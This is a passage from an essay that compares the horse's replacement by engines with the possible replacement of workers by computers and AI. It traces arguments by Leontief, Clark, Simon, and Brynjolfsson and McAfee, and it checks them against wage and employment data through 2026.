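This explanation works better for the twentieth century than for the nineteenth. Clark dates the rise in real wages from 1815, but English birth rates began their lasting decline only in the 1890s, so smaller families cannot have caused the first 75 years of rising wages. A scarcity of workers raises wages only while employers cannot replace them with machines, so the argument also depends on the human abilities Clark had already described.

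### From a warning to a forecast

Clark wrote in the draft, "The past in this, however, is no guide to the future." As long as computing power kept getting cheaper, the last scarce abilities of unskilled workers might lose their value. Their wages could then fall below what society regards as subsistence, and governments would have to support a large part of the population permanently.

Clark went further in an August 2009 article for the Washington Post, which Kevin Drum quoted in Mother Jones. He wrote that advances in computing suggested machines would sooner or later take over the remaining human skills. Unskilled Americans, he wrote, had gained little in real earnings over recent decades while average incomes had roughly doubled, and the earning power of low-skilled workers might already have passed its historical peak. He warned that basic wages could easily drop below what a family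 needs to live on without public assistance, and wondered whether 10, 20 or 100 million Americans would come to depend on it. Drum summarized Clark's remedy as high taxes on everyone else.

Clark's example was a complicated telephone transaction with United Airlines, which he had completed without speaking to a human. He thought the system was no less capable than the Indian call-center workers it had replaced. Three years earlier, in the draft, he had used call centers to show why companies still needed people.

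Drum answered that people had made much the same argument in the nineteenth century. Machines reduced the labor needed for each product, but output grew so much that everyone stayed employed. In his example, 10 percent of a thousand keeps as many people in work as 50 percent of two hundred. Still, he thought machines that replace brain power might be fundamentally different from machines that replace muscle. He also noted that the first steam engines, too, had seemed barely worth the trouble.

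A reader of Greenspun's post on the article was more skeptical. He argued that if technology were going to make less-skilled workers unemployable, it should have done so long ago, and that one telephone conversation with a robot was not hard evidence that the time had come. He was right about the conversation, but an observer in 1901 could have made his first argument about horses, which were more numerous than ever after more than a century of steam engines.

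## How the two versions differ and how each has held up

Writers who merge the two comparisons tend to lose the difference between Leontief's forecast and Clark's question about the past.

| | Leontief, 1979–1983 | Clark, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will workers displaced by computers find other work? | Why did machines not do to unskilled workers what they did to horses? |
| Kind of claim | A forecast without a date | A puzzle about the past, with a warning about the future |
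| Machine that replaces the horse | Mainly the tractor, on American farms | The internal combustion engine, in England |
| What sets people apart | They can reason, vote and own machines | They are dexterous and good at dealing with other people |
| Remedy | Shorter hours and income policy | None in the passage; elsewhere, public support |

Leontief and Clark both saw that the problem was pay, though Leontief is commonly read as worrying only about the number of jobs. Leontief's remarks on oats and Clark's on feed both make the point that pay cannot fall below upkeep.

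Employment figures since 1983 can count against Leontief's forecast. They can also count against the warning Clark added in his draft and sharpened in 2009, but not against his explanation of nineteenth-century wages.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of keeping a horse

The main objection to the comparison is based on comparative advantage. Nilsson quotes a 1977 statement of the principle by Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research. Simon argued that people would still have work even if machines became better at everything, because it would pay to put people on the tasks where they were least inferior. He conceded that the resulting wage might fall below subsistence.

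With that concession, Simon's position is very close to Clark's. A farm example from the 2025 essay on the history of horse employment shows how a horse can have a comparative advantage and still be replaced. The quantities come from the essay, but the prices are invented.

In a day, a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is a ton carried one mile). A tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it plows, while the horse gives up only 5. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in plowing. Each acre it plows frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles, worth $1.00 at 10 cents each.

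If the horse costs $1.20 a day to keep, the farmer loses 20 cents a day on it and gets rid of it. If he can cut its upkeep to $0.90 with smaller rations, he gains 10 cents a day and keeps it. Then more tractors and trucks arrive, and the price of haulage falls to 5 cents. The horse still plows its acre and has its comparative advantage, but it now earns only $0.50, and the farmer cannot cut its rations enough to break even without leaving it unable to work.

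The same reply applies to later versions of the objection. In 2015 the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues wrote that comparative advantage strongly suggested most workers would still have useful tasks to perform. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* parodies this reassurance by replacing "workers" with "horses". Someone could have written the parody's claim just as confidently a century earlier. Yet after the American horse population peaked, *Technological Progress Anxiety* notes, "at the margin the horse was not worth its feed and care".

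Simon's second argument does more to explain why workers have fared better. Bartlett (1984), in *Is Industrial Innovation Destroying Jobs?*, reports that Simon wrote in 1965 that almost all the gains from automation go to workers unless automation raises the interest rate. Clark found much the same in English history, where the return on capital did not rise and most of the gains went to wages. However, Simon's argument applies only if automation does not raise the interest rate, and nothing guarantees that this will continue to be true.

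### When feed gets cheaper too

Falling feed prices complicate the example. Tractors made horse feed cheaper as well as horse work, and the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, according to the 2025 essay. If the cost of keeping a horse falls as fast as its earnings, the horse is still worth keeping.

Upkeep did not fall as fast, because feed was only part of the cost. If half of the $0.90 goes on feed and the rest on stabling and care, halving the price of feed lowers upkeep to about $0.68, still more than the $0.50 the horse earns. The farmer's time was also becoming more expensive.

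In the discussion below the essay, its author accepted that this weakens the comparison. AI could lower the cost of far more things than the tractor did, including much of what people need to live. A worker whose pay falls by half is no worse off if prices fall by half too. He suggested thinking of the outcome as a race between technology that helps people work and technology that works without them. A simple model of this kind divides output, Y, between the two:

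Y = R·K_R + A·K_H^α·L^(1−α)

Here K_R is machinery that runs without people and R is its productivity. L is the number of workers, K_H is the equipment they use, and A is the productivity of people and equipment together. The exponent α, usually taken to be about one-third, measures how much the equipment contributes.

Owners put their capital where it earns most, so as R rises, they move it from workers' equipment into automatic machinery until the last dollar earns the same in both. With α at one-third, the real wage is proportional to A^1.5 / R^0.5. If automatic machinery improves by 10 percent a year, A has to grow by a little over 3 percent a year to keep wages level. If A grows by 2 percent, wages fall by nearly 2 percent a year and halve in under forty years.

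The model measures wages in goods, so it already accounts for lower prices. Everyone remains employable throughout, as comparative advantage requires. Whether they can live on what they earn depends on the two growth rates, and we can learn little about those rates from the history of horses. The model also treats all goods as one, although food and housing need land, which machines may not make much cheaper.

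### Brynjolfsson and McAfee's replies

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee used each version in turn while at MIT. According to Angry Bear's January 2012 blog post *Machines Replacing Humans*, their 2011 book *Race Against the Machine* quotes Clark's passage, including the line about a wage too low to pay for the horses' feed.

The blogger thought the book should have gone on to ask why the horses could not keep earning a living wage. He answered that horses cannot learn to drive a train or a tractor, so the new machines replaced them instead of making their work more valuable. People can learn, but he doubted that all of them could learn enough, and he proposed a much larger Earned Income Tax Credit, the American tax credit that tops up low earnings. This is close to Leontief's income policy. One reader pointed out that replacing horses also put people out of work, since many had made a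 skilled living working with them.

Four years later, Brynjolfsson and McAfee used Leontief's version in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* to argue against the idea that unlimited human wants guarantee full employment. Americans' demand for transport has grown enormously since 1900, but hardly any of that growth has gone to horses. They wrote that an observer at the start of the twentieth century could have formulated a "lump of equine labor fallacy". The name is modeled on the lump of labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is only a fixed amount of work to do. Horse numbers had grown sixfold in sixty years, so anyone worried about horses would have seemed to be making an elementary mistake.

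They then argued that Leontief had missed several important differences between people and horses, including that people can vote and own capital. This is somewhat unfair, because Leontief had himself noted in 1979 and 1983 that people can vote, and his Iowa farmer prospered because he owned his machines.

Their strongest argument was about human contact, which Clark had also discussed. People want human company, and machines cannot provide it, however capable they become. People go to plays and sports events to admire what other people can do. They return to a bar partly for the welcome, and a good teacher or therapist helps them through a personal bond.

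This is a good reason to expect some human work to survive, but it doesn't tell us how much. Horses have kept some work for a similar reason. The 2025 essay points out that the jobs left to them, such as racing and pony rides, mostly require a horse, and these jobs never came close to replacing the ones horses lost on farms and in the streets. Customers also have to be willing to pay extra for a person, and Clark himself had been satisfied with United Airlines' automated telephone system. They have to be able to pay, too, and as the magazine Commonweal observes in a defense of Leontief's comparison, most consumers are also workers who buy what they consume with their wages.

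Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought there was "a real possibility" that overall demand for human labor would decline, and they did not claim that human contact would be enough to prevent it. If demand did decline, people who owned machines could live on the income from them, and voters could choose to share that income with everyone else. Their model was Alaska, which pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue.

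Alaska's dividend was only $1,884 in 2014, or about $7,500 for a family of four. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also quote the economist Thomas Piketty, who found that the poorer half of the population has generally owned little more than 5 percent of total wealth. The right to own capital does not help someone who has none, and a worker whose wages are already falling will struggle to start saving. The right to vote is more useful because it does not depend on wealth, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee noted that people can also revolt if voting fails.

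Ownership and redistribution protect people's incomes after their work has lost its value, but they do not protect the value of the work, so they do not refute Leontief's prediction about labor. In 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee also predicted that machines were unlikely to replace human labor within a decade, and they were right.

### The 2025 essay

The 2025 essay says that most economists scoff at Leontief's comparison because his forecasts failed. It defends the comparison but starts with the optimists' case, arguing that the history of horses before 1900 illustrates nearly every reason economists give for not worrying about machines. A horse towing a canal boat could move about fifty times as much as one pulling a cart, and some observers expected canals to greatly reduce the need for horses. Instead, cheaper transport led people to ship much more, and overall demand for horses held up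 or grew.

These reasons all failed once engines could do nearly all of a horse's tasks. In 1915, a tractor maker still assured farmers in a booklet that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs. The author concludes that if AI becomes a general substitute for people, no economic law rules out permanent mass unemployment.

A writer in Commonweal reaches a similar view by different reasoning. He accepts that people and horses have little in common as workers, since a person can retrain for all kinds of jobs while a horse can only pull and carry. But he thinks the comparison depends on the machines, and holds if machine learning turns out to be as general as the engine was.

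Both arguments are conditional. They refute the claim that lasting technological unemployment is impossible, but neither includes an estimate of how likely it is or when it might happen.

### The record since 1983

Leontief wrote when unemployment was unusually high. In 1982 he saw a "chronic increase in unemployment" from one business cycle to the next, and the American rate stayed above 10 percent from that September until the following June. Bartlett, writing in 1984, compared worrying about Leontief's scenario to worrying about the sun burning out. He thought such fears mostly followed the unemployment rate. An earlier scare about automation grew as the rate reached 6.5 percent in 1961 and faded as it fell to 3.4 percent by 1969.

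Bartlett has been more accurate about unemployment so far. Conversable Economist lists several periods after 1983 when the rate was 5.5 percent or lower, and in November 2026 it was 4.0 percent. The Austrian projection also failed. It put unemployment at 10 percent in 1990 if working hours did not fall, but the actual rate was a little over 5 percent on the national count. Some Austrian industries had shortened their working week by then, so this is an imperfect test of the projection.

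The unemployment rate is a poor measure of what happened to horses, though. Owners got rid of the animals they did not need, so hardly any would have counted as unemployed. People who stop looking for work also drop out of the count. According to Commonweal, the share of American men aged 25 to 54 who were not working rose from one in 20 in the 1960s to three in 20 by the time the economist Lawrence Summers began to take technological unemployment seriously. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the rate fell that month because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million in a year.

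One economist Rainey quotes took this as a sign of full employment, with few people left to hire. If workers were that scarce, their real wages should have been rising, but hourly pay grew by 3 percent over the year and prices by 3.7 percent. The 2025 essay puts median real wages not much above their 1979 level. Wages have neither collapsed as the horse's earnings did nor repeated the gains Clark described.

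Leontief's forecast has held up best on labor's share of income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put that share at 52.8 percent of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. It had been 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. At the old share, workers would have received about 21 percent more from the same output. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that by a broader measure, pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 with a figure below half.

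Computers are only one possible cause. GDN Online also names weaker unions and globalization, though Leontief had expected industries to come back from low-wage countries. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2026) found that the fall since the pandemic resembles earlier ones in how it follows the business cycle and in how much of it comes from shifts between parts of the economy, which is a reason not to blame it on recent AI.

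The clearest evidence about AI concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used payroll records to track employment after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11 percent in the most AI-exposed occupations and grown about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread displacement across the economy.

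Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. Horse numbers fell similarly because breeders raised fewer colts, but a young person who misses one job can look for another. Employment fell where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and held steady or grew where they use it to assist workers.

The losses were also concentrated in work that relies on knowledge people can write down and teach from books. This fits Leontief's premise that a machine can replace anyone who follows specific instructions. It fits Clark's warning less well, since he was worried about the unskilled. But the exposed occupations examined by SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, include customer service. Clark had used that work in 2006 to show why companies still needed people, and in 2009 to suggest that they might not.

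Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Part of it opened before AI was widely used, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. So far the gap has appeared in employment but hardly at all in base pay, whereas both Leontief and Clark expected machines to push wages down.
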